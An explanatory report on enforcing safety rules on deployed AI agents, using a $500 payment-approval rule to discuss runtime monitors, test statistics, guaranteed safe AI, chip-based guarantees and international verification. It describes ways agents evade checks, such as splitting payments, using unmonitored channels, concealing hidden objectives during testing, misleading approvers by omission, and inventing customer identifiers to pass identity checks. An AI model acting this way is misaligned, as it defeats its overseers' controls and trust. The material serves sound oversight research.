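# Enforcing safety rules on deployed AI systems: institutions, evidence and the limits of surface-level assurance

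## Safety invariants and the bodies that could enforce them

A deployed AI system consists of a model, which turns inputs into outputs, together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and operators, in use by customers or inside the company that made it. Many such systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and act on other software by sending messages, changing files or spending money. Companies and governments increasingly promise that these systems will keep certain safety rules at all times. The value of such a promise depends on how precisely the rule is stated, and on whether anyone has the access to check it and the power to act when it is broken. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) link recent calls for better checking to a series of breaches in which agents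 hacked into government data and leaked information about users.

### The payment rule

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its accounts inbox and its bank so that the agent can pay invoices that arrive by email. The company forbids any payment above $500 without a person's approval. This is a safety invariant, a rule that must hold at every moment the system runs. The word "invariant" comes from software engineering, and researchers now apply it to agents. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must have no network access once it has read a sensitive file, and proves mathematically that a written policy satisfies invariants of this sort.

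For a machine to enforce the payment rule correctly, each approval must name the payment it covers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a rule of the same form: a financial action is a violation if no approval came before it in the same run. Taken literally, this accepts any earlier approval, so a manager who approves a $600 payment at nine o'clock has also cleared a $60,000 payment at ten. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes one way to tie an approval to a specific payment. Each request receives a random identifier, and whoever vouches for a condition signs a statement containing that identifier and an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse old evidence for a new action.

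An agent can also get around a limit on single payments by splitting them. Two payments of $400 to the same supplier satisfy a rule that one payment of $800 would break. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) gives a similar email and payments assistant a daily cap on the total sent to any one recipient. This cap prevents splitting within one day to one recipient, but an agent can still evade it by spreading the money over several accounts or several days.

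### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish rules like this one from another type of requirement. The standard definitions come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which models one run of a program as an endless sequence of states and a property as the set of acceptable runs. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite opening stretch σᵢ such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every possible continuation β. This means that any breach happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it. The payment rule is a safety property because once $600 has left the account without approval, no later event makes that run acceptable.

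A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually pays every valid invoice. Every finite stretch α can be followed by some continuation β that puts the whole run in P. However long an invoice has waited, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so no finite log can prove a breach.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, they take the smallest safety property that contains it, then form a second set from P and all the runs outside that safety property. This second set is a liveness property, and its intersection with the safety property is exactly P. The company's full requirement, that the agent pay every valid invoice and pay nothing above $500 without approval, therefore splits into two parts that need separate treatment.

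An agent that never pays anybody keeps the payment rule perfectly, so a clean record on the invariant is no evidence that the system is useful, and a company whose agent blocks too much has a reason to loosen the rule. A program that must allow or block each action before it happens can enforce only safety properties, as Ray proves. Rule-writers can often make a failure to act detectable by adding a deadline. An agent breaches the rule "Pay every valid invoice within thirty days" if an invoice is still unpaid at the end of the thirtieth day. A program that only blocks actions still cannot make the payment happen, but anyone who reads the log can see that it was missed.

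### Three kinds of claim and the evidence for each

The payment rule concerns observable actions. To show that the rule is followed, the company has to show that every payment must pass the approval check before it reaches the bank, that the log is complete, and that neither the agent nor an unauthorised employee can change the check. This evidence is about how the system is built and run, so nobody needs to know why the agent wanted to make a payment. It is enough because software can read the amount and the approval exactly. Another of Ray's rules forbids the assistant to email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Software can check the list exactly, but deciding whether a message contains personal information takes judgement, and whoever or whatever decides (in practice often another model) will sometimes be wrong. The company's claim about this rule therefore has to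 be about how often the safeguard fails.

Limits on how often a failure may occur need their own kind of evidence. A company might claim, for example, that fewer than one payment in a million goes to the wrong account. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a safety property, and in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound as its normal form. If the test payments are independent and resemble real ones, a tester needs about three million in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, since (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about three million. For the most critical conventional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby give a typical target of less than one failure in a billion demands, which would take about three billion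 tests without a failure.

They conclude that such targets also require a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible at present for machine-learned components. They propose guarding the AI with simpler, conventionally engineered components and basing the claim on those. For the payment agent, this means relying on the approval check in the bank software, whatever the model's error rate.

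The hardest claims to verify are those that a model lacks some latent property, meaning a feature its outputs may not reveal, such as a hidden objective. For example, the company might say that its agent has no tendency to favour a particular account when unobserved. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model which conceals such an objective during testing leaves the same record as one which never had it, so more clean results of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. They accept behavioural evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs on chosen tasks, as sufficient for setting bounds on bias or robustness and for showing that a capability is present. To show the absence of hidden objectives or deception, they call for evidence from the model's internal computations, but concede that the methods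 for reading these are not yet mature enough to settle the matter alone. Outside checkers also rarely have the access needed to gather such evidence, a shortfall known as the audit gap.

A company does not always need to claim that its agent has no hidden objective. If the approval check works, even an agent with a hidden objective cannot move more than $500 at a time without a person's agreement. This protection is partial because the agent could still make many small payments or mislead the person who approves the large ones.

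### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification and enforcement

These five words name activities that establish different things, although people often use them interchangeably. The table's definitions of evaluation, verification and audit follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models.

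| Activity | Meaning | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or an organisation | Feed the agent 1,000 invoices, some of them forged, and count the errors |
| Verification | Confirming whether one specific claim is true | Try to send $600 without approval by every route to the bank |
| Audit | A systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims | Compare bank statements with approval records and interview the approvers |
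| Certification | A formal statement by a recognised body that something meets a standard | Issue a certificate for the company's payment controls |
| Enforcement | Preventing a breach, or stopping the system or imposing a penalty after one | Block the payment; suspend the agent; fine the company |

The meanings of "audit", "assurance" and "verification" vary. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examining the technology, and "assurance" for examining both the technology and the process behind it. Computer scientists often use "verification" in a stricter sense, to mean a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A statement that a system has been "verified" is therefore of little use until the reader knows which claim was checked and how.

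What a check can show also depends on whether it covers the model, the deployed system or the organisation. A test of the model can measure how often it recognises a forged invoice, but only a test of the deployed system can establish whether the payment tool asks for approval. Finding out who may raise the $500 limit, and whether the approvers read what they approve, requires examining the organisation. Good results at one level do not carry over to another, and Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the assumption that they do. Kalkar and colleagues would confine each finding to a defined version, setting and use, and have checkers look again when the developer updates the model. They note that the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening may warrant an independent check.

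The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that this is because hazards lie in the environment where a system operates, so a component cannot be called safe in isolation. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 instead sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a study of AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, stresses that conformity with the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system, so a certified company could still have a payment tool that skips the approval check.

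### The enforcement chain

For a rule to bind anyone, someone has to write it, someone has to gather evidence about whether the system follows it, someone independent has to check that evidence, and someone must be able to stop the system or punish a breach. In the payment company, these might be the finance director, the engineers who keep the logs, an outside auditor, and the board or a regulator. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives a similar list for international norms: a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish violations credibly.

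Older institutions already work this way. Salfeld-Nebgen gives the example of a doctor prescribing a controlled drug. Nobody supervises the doctor's reasoning, but the prescription requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, each from a separate source. The arrangement suits AI agents because it does not depend on understanding the model.

Kalkar and colleagues add conditions on who may hold which role when independent verification organisations, private bodies that governments license or designate, check AI systems. In their scheme, those who set rules do not apply them, those who apply rules do not police themselves, and those who pay for a check do not control it. The checker's findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide how to act on them. Several of the bodies in this scheme do not exist yet.

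Safety assurance can fail at any single step, and in aviation the faulty step has usually been the rule itself. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements. Their main example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the design of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, did not deal with the hazard of one faulty sensor. Aviation has slow, expensive and well-understood methods of checking code. AI developers have no equivalent for a learned model, so they have to work out how to show that the system follows the rule as well as how to write the right one.

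Evidence can also be authentic but wrong. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, a signed approval proves who signed it, but not that the signed statement is true. A clerk who clears two hundred payments an hour has little time to check each one, but the signed records will still be authentic.

### Surface-level assurance and structural risk

Surface-level assurance relies on sampled outputs or documents, without checking what produces the behaviour or whether the safeguards work. The payment company might present a thousand correctly paid invoices and a written approval policy, both genuine. If the agent never tried to make a large payment without approval in those cases, the results would look the same with the approval check switched off. One attempt to send $600 without approval, in the configuration the company uses, is better evidence about the rule, though the invoices remain good evidence about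 ordinary accuracy. Seth and Sankarapu make a similar distinction with the term "fragile assurance", for claims that outsiders cannot reproducibly check or that go further than the structure of the evidence supports. They add that a fragile claim may well be true.

A structural risk assessment asks how the model, its safeguards, the organisation and the setting of use could together cause harm. It is needed because parts that each work correctly can fail in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby call these "system failures" and often trace them to analysts who drew the system's boundary too narrowly. For example, suppose a forged invoice for $40,000 reaches the agent. The agent summarises it accurately, a manager reads the summary and approves it, and the payment tool finds a valid approval. The money goes to a criminal even though the invariant has held throughout. Separate tests of the model,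 the tool and the approval procedure could all find no fault, because the weakness is that the manager relies on a summary of a document nobody authenticated.

Brundage and colleagues' glossary uses "structural risk" in another sense, taken from Zwetsloot and Dafoe: harm that arises from incentives and competition among many actors, even when nobody misuses the technology and no system malfunctions. To show how such pressures contribute to accidents, Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that system off. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to the project. An assessment of the car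 and the company could have found the disabled braking system, but learning whether rival companies had reason to make the same choice would require examining the market. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose regulation and legal liability as remedies, which apply to all the competitors at once.

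## Enforcing rules while an AI system runs

The payment company can enforce its $500 rule with a runtime monitor, a program that watches a system's actions as they happen and blocks those that would break a rule. The monitor sits between the agent and the bank. It checks only the structured requests the agent sends when it calls a tool and has no access to the model's reasoning.

### A monitor for the payment rule

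Suppose the agent reads an invoice for $800 and asks the bank tool to pay that sum to the supplier's account, quoting invoice 4417. The monitor intercepts the request before it reaches the bank and looks up its own record of invoice 4417, which shows whether a person has approved the payment and whether the agent has already made it. This record is the monitor's state, and the agent must not be able to write to it. The monitor then checks the request and the state against the rule. The amount is above $500 and nobody has approved the payment, so it cannot go ahead as requested.

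A monitor can allow a request, block it and return a reason, change it (for example, turn the payment into a draft that the bank does not execute), or ask a person. For invoice 4417, it asks the manager and sends the amount, the account and the original invoice. If the manager agrees, the monitor records an approval for exactly that amount and account, releases the payment and marks the invoice as paid.

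The rule fits in a small state machine, with one copy for each invoice. Every invoice starts as "unapproved".

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | The agent requests a payment of $500 or less | Paid |
| Unapproved | A person approves a stated amount and account | Approved |
| Approved | The agent requests exactly the approved payment | Paid |

The monitor blocks any payment request that matches no row. The machine is slightly stricter than the original rule because it also prevents the agent from paying the same invoice twice.

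Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), calls a machine of this kind a security automaton. It has a set of states, one or more initial states, a set of inputs (here the requests and approvals) and a transition function δ, which gives the states that may follow each combination of state and input. When the automaton reads an input s, it replaces its set of current states Q′ with the union of δ(q, s) over every q in Q′. If that union is empty, the automaton rejects the input.

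### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

Schneider studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating system security kernels are examples. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, because their only information about the program is the steps they have observed.

The monitor observes one run of the program, so it can enforce only rules that can be judged from that run alone. A rule that a confidential salary figure must not influence a payment fails this condition, because checking it requires knowing what the agent would have paid if the figure had been different, and the log of a single run does not contain that information. The monitor also cannot predict what the program will do next. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop it at once, even if a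 later step could have put things right, because the program might end before reaching that step. Finally, the monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it will never act. A rule that meets all these conditions is called a safety property.

However, a halting monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, so the wait can still exceed the limit. The monitor cannot enforce the thirty-day deadline for paying invoices for the same reason. If the limit counted program steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program before the last permitted step.

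The theorem also assumes that every relevant action reaches the monitor and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that a rule about sending must cover them all. The payment agent might use the bank tool, type a card number into a supplier's website, or email a colleague to ask for a transfer. A monitor on the bank tool cannot stop payments made the other two ways, even if it enforces its rule perfectly on the tool itself.

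If a monitor cannot enforce a rule exactly, it can enforce a stricter rule that implies it. The company could forbid the agent from making any more payments in a run once it has opened the salary file. This guarantees that the figure does not influence later payments, but it also blocks many harmless ones.

A monitor that can edit a program's actions has more power than one that can only halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed such monitors in *Edit automata* (2005). An edit automaton can suppress an action that the program attempts and insert actions on the program's behalf, so it can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every payment needs a matching entry in the company's ledger. If the agent pays first, a monitor that can only halt the program must either stop it before it can make the entry or let it continue with no guarantee that the entry will follow.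 An editing monitor can hold the payment back until the agent submits the entry and then release both, so no payment goes out without a matching entry.

Schneider had found that letting a monitor notify the program of a violation, so that it can try another step, does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Editing enlarges it because the monitor can keep an action pending without any effect on the outside world. This works only if the agent can continue without that action's result. An agent that needs the bank's confirmation number before it can write the ledger entry would wait forever.

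### Tools for language-model agents

Researchers have built several monitors for agents based on language models. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule specifies a trigger, the conditions to check and the response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or make the model re-examine its plan.

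To test the tool, Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, thirty in each of 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, the agent's programs did not contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%, in line with the headline result of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. In simulated household tasks for a robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted ten to twenty-five seconds, but a rule that asks a person must also wait for the answer.

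Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the results measure protection against dangers they already knew about. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the cases, and those rules flagged 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. Some of o1's rules protected only the files named in the examples, and a rule against unsafe pouring banned all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a houseplant.

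General rules produce many more false alarms. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replays recorded agent runs through a monitor with five broad rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action, such as moving money or deleting data. The monitor flagged 70% of the successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent and 29% of the harmless runs. In about half of the successful attacks, the alarm came before the final harmful step, and in another 18% it came at that step. On banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rule requiring approval for transfers flagged every transfer, including legitimate ones.

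Payment history helped the monitor tell harmless runs from attacks. A rule against any unapproved transfer flagged 44% of the harmless banking runs, while a rule against transfers to payees absent from earlier account records flagged 24%. The narrower rule also caught fewer successful attacks, 70% instead of 79%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 such runs with various models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none. An attacker may be able to insert false entries into the history that the monitor relies on. In the researchers' tests, accepting only data returned by a lookup the agent had actually made closed this gap without reducing detection. The researchers did not rerun the agents, so the study cannot show how the agents would have reacted to a blocked action.

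Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested runtime checks on agents in a simulated airline's customer service. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable booking. As a result, 78% of the failures of an agent using GPT-4o mini produced no error message. The researchers added four small programs that read the database before each change and rejected changes that broke policy. The agent's share of correctly completed tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs reproduced the gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, on fewer runs. The checks required no extra model calls.

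Nearly all of the gain came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another of the four checks was right only 5% of the time. A good overall result can hide a bad check, so a company needs evidence for each one separately. Reddy and colleagues also designed the system to let an action through if a check crashed, to avoid unnecessary blocks. A company that has promised to keep the $500 rule at every moment would have to block the action instead.

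In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) obtained worse results when a language model did the checking. They tested two small open-weight models on simulated airline and shop tasks, with the same model acting as both agent and checker. After a block, agents went on to complete at most 21% of tasks, and almost none of the harder shop tasks. In most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. Checking, retrying and the separate planning step in these designs together multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8. Agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. After three rejected attempts in one turn, the system accepted the last proposal to keep the conversation going, so it did not enforce its rules against a persistent agent.

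The weak models and the type of check each explain part of the difference from Reddy and colleagues' results. A program can read a fare class from a database exactly, whereas a model judging a conversation is sometimes wrong. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety improvement, but that their guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence of steps. They can therefore miss harm that builds up over many individually permitted actions.

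### A rule with no matching event

"Do not deceive" is a reasonable rule for the payment agent, but the state machine has no event for deception. The monitor receives the text of a message, but whether that text deceives depends on what the model internally represents as true and what the reader will conclude, and the log contains neither. For example, the agent could accurately tell the manager that a supplier is on the approved list, but mislead the manager by omitting that it added the supplier itself that morning.

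*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* gives some idea of how much a monitor misses when the harm lies in the content. In one collection of 571 recorded runs, most of the unsafe cases involved problems such as privacy leaks, misinformation and bad advice. The monitor flagged 24% of the unsafe runs and 16% of the safe ones, which is hardly better than chance.

The company can replace the rule "do not deceive" with a narrower one that software can check exactly, such as requiring every amount and account number in a summary to match the original invoice. This prevents one form of deception. The company can also have a second model judge each message, but that model will sometimes be wrong. Neither method enforces the original rule, so the evidence would not support a public promise that the system does not deceive.

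### One large payment split into many

Suppose a fraudster wants $60,000 and sends the agent 120 invoices for $500 each. Every invoice starts as unapproved and every request is within the limit, so the monitor applies its rule correctly all 120 times as the state machine moves each invoice to "paid".

A cap on each recipient, like Ray's, would prevent this if the monitor kept a running total. It could allow a payment of a dollars to recipient r at time t without approval only if

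a + S(r, t) ≤ 500,

where S(r, t) is the sum of all unapproved payments to r in the preceding 24 hours. A rolling window is better than a calendar day, which would allow $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. Rules of this type need a richer language than the simplest ones in use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that basic temporal logic, which deals in true or false statements about the order of events, cannot calculate quantities over a rolling window without a special encoding. Languages that can do the arithmetic exist. Memory is not a serious obstacle either. Schneider mentions safety properties that require unlimited storage, but the payment monitor has to keep only one day of transactions.

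The cap still fails if the fraudster uses 120 accounts, so the harder problem is deciding which accounts belong to the same recipient. The monitor would need a reliable register of who owns each account, which cannot be built from the log of the agent's actions. Somebody has to compile the register and keep it correct, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the register. A limit on the agent's total spending works without knowing who owns the accounts, but it will also interrupt legitimate work on busy days.

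### Two agents that each keep their limit

The company now adds a second agent in another department. Each agent may spend up to $10,000 a day, and a monitor enforces each limit. The finance director has also limited the company's total spending through agents to $15,000 a day. On a busy day, each agent spends $9,000. Both monitors have worked, but the company has spent $18,000, which is $3,000 over the director's limit.

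Schneider's analysis explains what went wrong. Monitors that run together enforce the conjunction of their rules, meaning that all the rules hold at once. If x and y are the two agents' spending in dollars, the monitors guarantee that x ≤ 10,000 and y ≤ 10,000, which implies only that x + y ≤ 20,000. No monitor had the $15,000 rule or the information to check it.

The company can lower each limit to $7,500, which keeps total spending within the overall limit but leaves money unused when one department is busy and the other is not. Alternatively, both monitors can draw on one budget tracked in a shared ledger. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes how many current tools check an action when the agent proposes it. If both agents propose a payment at the same moment, both may pass a check against the same remaining budget before either payment is recorded. The ledger therefore has to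 check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step.

Combining test results for the parts does not solve the problem. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a format for attaching safety evidence to each component and rules for merging it automatically. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 form a voting group, which receives the lower score. The paper allows other formulas, and limits on a shared resource need one that adds them up. Taking the lower score would give the pair of payment agents a perfect record, because each has a perfect record on its own limit.

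Safe parts can also form an unsafe whole when no quantities are involved. Suppose one agent maintains the list of suppliers and may add any company that emails a valid tax number. Another agent may make small payments to anyone on the list. A stranger can then get money by sending two emails, although both agents follow their rules. The safety case for the paying agent depended on a person having vetted every supplier on the list, and the other agent's permissions made that assumption false. Any argument that a part is safe depends on assumptions about what the part is connected to, so it may fail when something else changes. Bloomfield and Rushby include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2008 banking collapse among the failures in which unexpected interactions of this kind played a part.

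### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious approach is to prove in advance that an AI system will stay within its limits, taking its surroundings into account. Dalrymple and colleagues set out this approach in 2024 as "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of a breach.

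For the payment agents, the world model would describe the bank, the approval procedure, the supplier list and how invoices arrive. The specification might require that the probability of paying anyone without a genuine claim stays below one in a million per day. The verifier would consider every sequence of actions the agents could take together. In principle this would catch both the overspent budget and the problem with the supplier list, because the proof covers the combined system.

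But the proof is about the world model, and no proof can show that the model matches the world. Let ε be the verifier's proved bound, and let d be the largest difference between any event's probability in the world model and its real probability. The real probability of a breach can then be as high as ε + d. If ε is one in a billion but d might be one in a thousand, the company can claim only a bound of about one in a thousand. For such rare failures, measuring d by observation is as impractical as testing the system directly. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs make the verifier's job easier but do not reduce d.

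One reply is that the world model can be deliberately pessimistic, allowing for everything a supplier might do instead of predicting what the supplier will do. A monitor can also switch the system to a safe fallback when events contradict the model. This is convincing for a narrow setting such as a bank's ledger, whose operations people have defined exactly. It is much less convincing where the model must include human behaviour. If its builders assumed that invoices are genuine, a forged one leads to a loss even though the proof remains valid.

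Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They favour simpler guards around the AI, but they recognise that many guards also depend on machine learning. For example, a guard that keeps a self-driving car away from other vehicles usually needs machine learning to locate them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing this dependence by using several different sensing methods, each with narrowly defined operating conditions.

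### Guarantees built into AI chips

A monitor works only as long as the system's owner leaves it switched on. A company that wants to control its agent has good reason to do so, but a regulator or a rival government may not trust the company. Hardware-enabled guarantees would build the check into the chips that run AI. *Part III* of a series on a flexible version of this technology (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would give outsiders reliable statements about what the chip has done or will do. In a stricter form, it would also block work that breaks an agreed rule.

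Rival states would have to trust the device, and Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security designs not to be good enough for that. They suggest, among other things, putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. States would also have to create a registry of factories, chips and data centres, and an international body to supervise production.

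As a production check, Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If the supply contains 1,000 compromised devices, the probability that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is useful protection against an attacker who wants to train a large model in secret, because that would take many compromised devices. But an attacker may need only one to steal a finished model, and the sample would miss it 99.9% of the time. Other defences, such as randomly assigning devices to customers, would have to protect against that kind of theft.

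### Six ways to verify an agreement between states

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such chips in a wider verification scheme. It considers rules on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, such as a requirement to test a powerful model before its wide release. A state would have to verify that the other side's declared chip use follows the rules and that there is no undeclared use. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence. A complete version of each could in principle verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover one another's weaknesses.

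| Layer | What it would show | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, models and data the chips used, from logs that the chips produce | Open and thoroughly vetted designs, a way to recognise disguised work, adoption by leading chipmakers |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Suitable taps, a method of analysing the data, small computing clusters that both sides trust |
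| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether total computing use matches the declared total | Suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, good estimates of the power a task should need, tests for code and data built to fool a partial re-run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | No complex technology, but success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
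| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | No complex technology, but some people may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and other violations | Methods exist, but other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

States could start with the layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues think determined states could probably get around the layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on the missing parts. Even a complete system would verify only compliance with the technical rule, such as whether a model scored below a threshold on a test, and not whether the threshold was the right one. The scheme also leaves out small-scale use, so it would not cover a single company's payment agent.

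A lock built into a chip can stop a forbidden training run on that chip, but it adds little against an owner who can move the work to chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie describe two ways to obtain such chips: secretly making them without the guarantee processor, and stockpiling ordinary chips that are legal to own. To prevent this, other states would have to find all large collections of chips, which is the second of Baker and colleagues' tasks. They could then detect a violation and respond with sanctions or other pressure, whether or not the chips have locks, but the owner could still break the rule on any chips they missed.

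Locks are more useful where a violation could cause damage before anyone could respond, or where the user has no alternative supply, as with a customer who rents computing power or a thief who steals a few devices. Locks also give power to whoever controls them. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend caution with any verification device that can also enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve each use of its enforcement power.

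## What tests of an AI system can prove

A runtime monitor can stop a large payment that nobody approved, but it cannot establish how often the payment agent misreads an invoice or misleads a manager. Companies mostly rely on tests to estimate those rates. A test with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below a limit set by the number of cases, and only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test.

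### The arithmetic of a clean record

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean payments, and the same calculation works for any number of tests. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability is 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

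After 10,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If customers use the system 10 million times a day, a failure rate at that bound means about 3,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the tests don't support a tighter bound at the same confidence level. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million tests with no failures. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

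Engineers met this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft controls. Such software might have to keep the probability of failure below one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which means running for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

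Developers can also try to predict a program's reliability by fixing each bug they find and projecting the improvement forward. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

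Testers can run many copies of a language model at once, so a large company may be able to afford 30 million short tests. But somebody also has to judge whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out. A person who took one minute per invoice would need 500,000 hours. A second model can judge faster, but if it overlooks the same forged invoices as the agent, those failures will be missing from the record however many tests the company runs.

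The same difficulty arises when a company adds a second model as a safeguard. Suppose the agent accepts one forged invoice in a thousand, and a checking model also misses one in a thousand. The company can multiply these rates and claim a combined rate of one in a million only if the two models fail independently. If both miss the same forgeries, the combined rate is still one in a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, even for separately written programs. Bloomfield and Rushby think that a second, differently built component probably makes a system safer, but that it is hard to show how much safer.

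Testing does support claims at more ordinary levels of reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that developers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore adds that when engineers can do this, they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Supporting a claim that the payment agent makes fewer than one error in a thousand invoices would take about 3,000 tests without an error, which even a small company could run.

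### When real use differs from the tests

The 3/n bound assumes that the tester draws cases at random from the mix the system will handle in use. Leaving out even a rare kind of case can greatly raise the bound. Suppose one invoice in a thousand is handwritten and the test set contains none. Ten million uses a day would include 10,000 handwritten invoices, and the tests provide no evidence about them. The agent could fail on all of them, so the bound rises from about 3,000 failures a day to about 13,000.

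Near-duplicates in the test set make the evidence look stronger than it is. A company might produce 10,000 test invoices by changing the names and amounts on 100 templates. If the agent either handles every version of a template correctly or fails on all of them, the company has in effect run 100 tests. If the agent passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 100, not 3 in 10,000.

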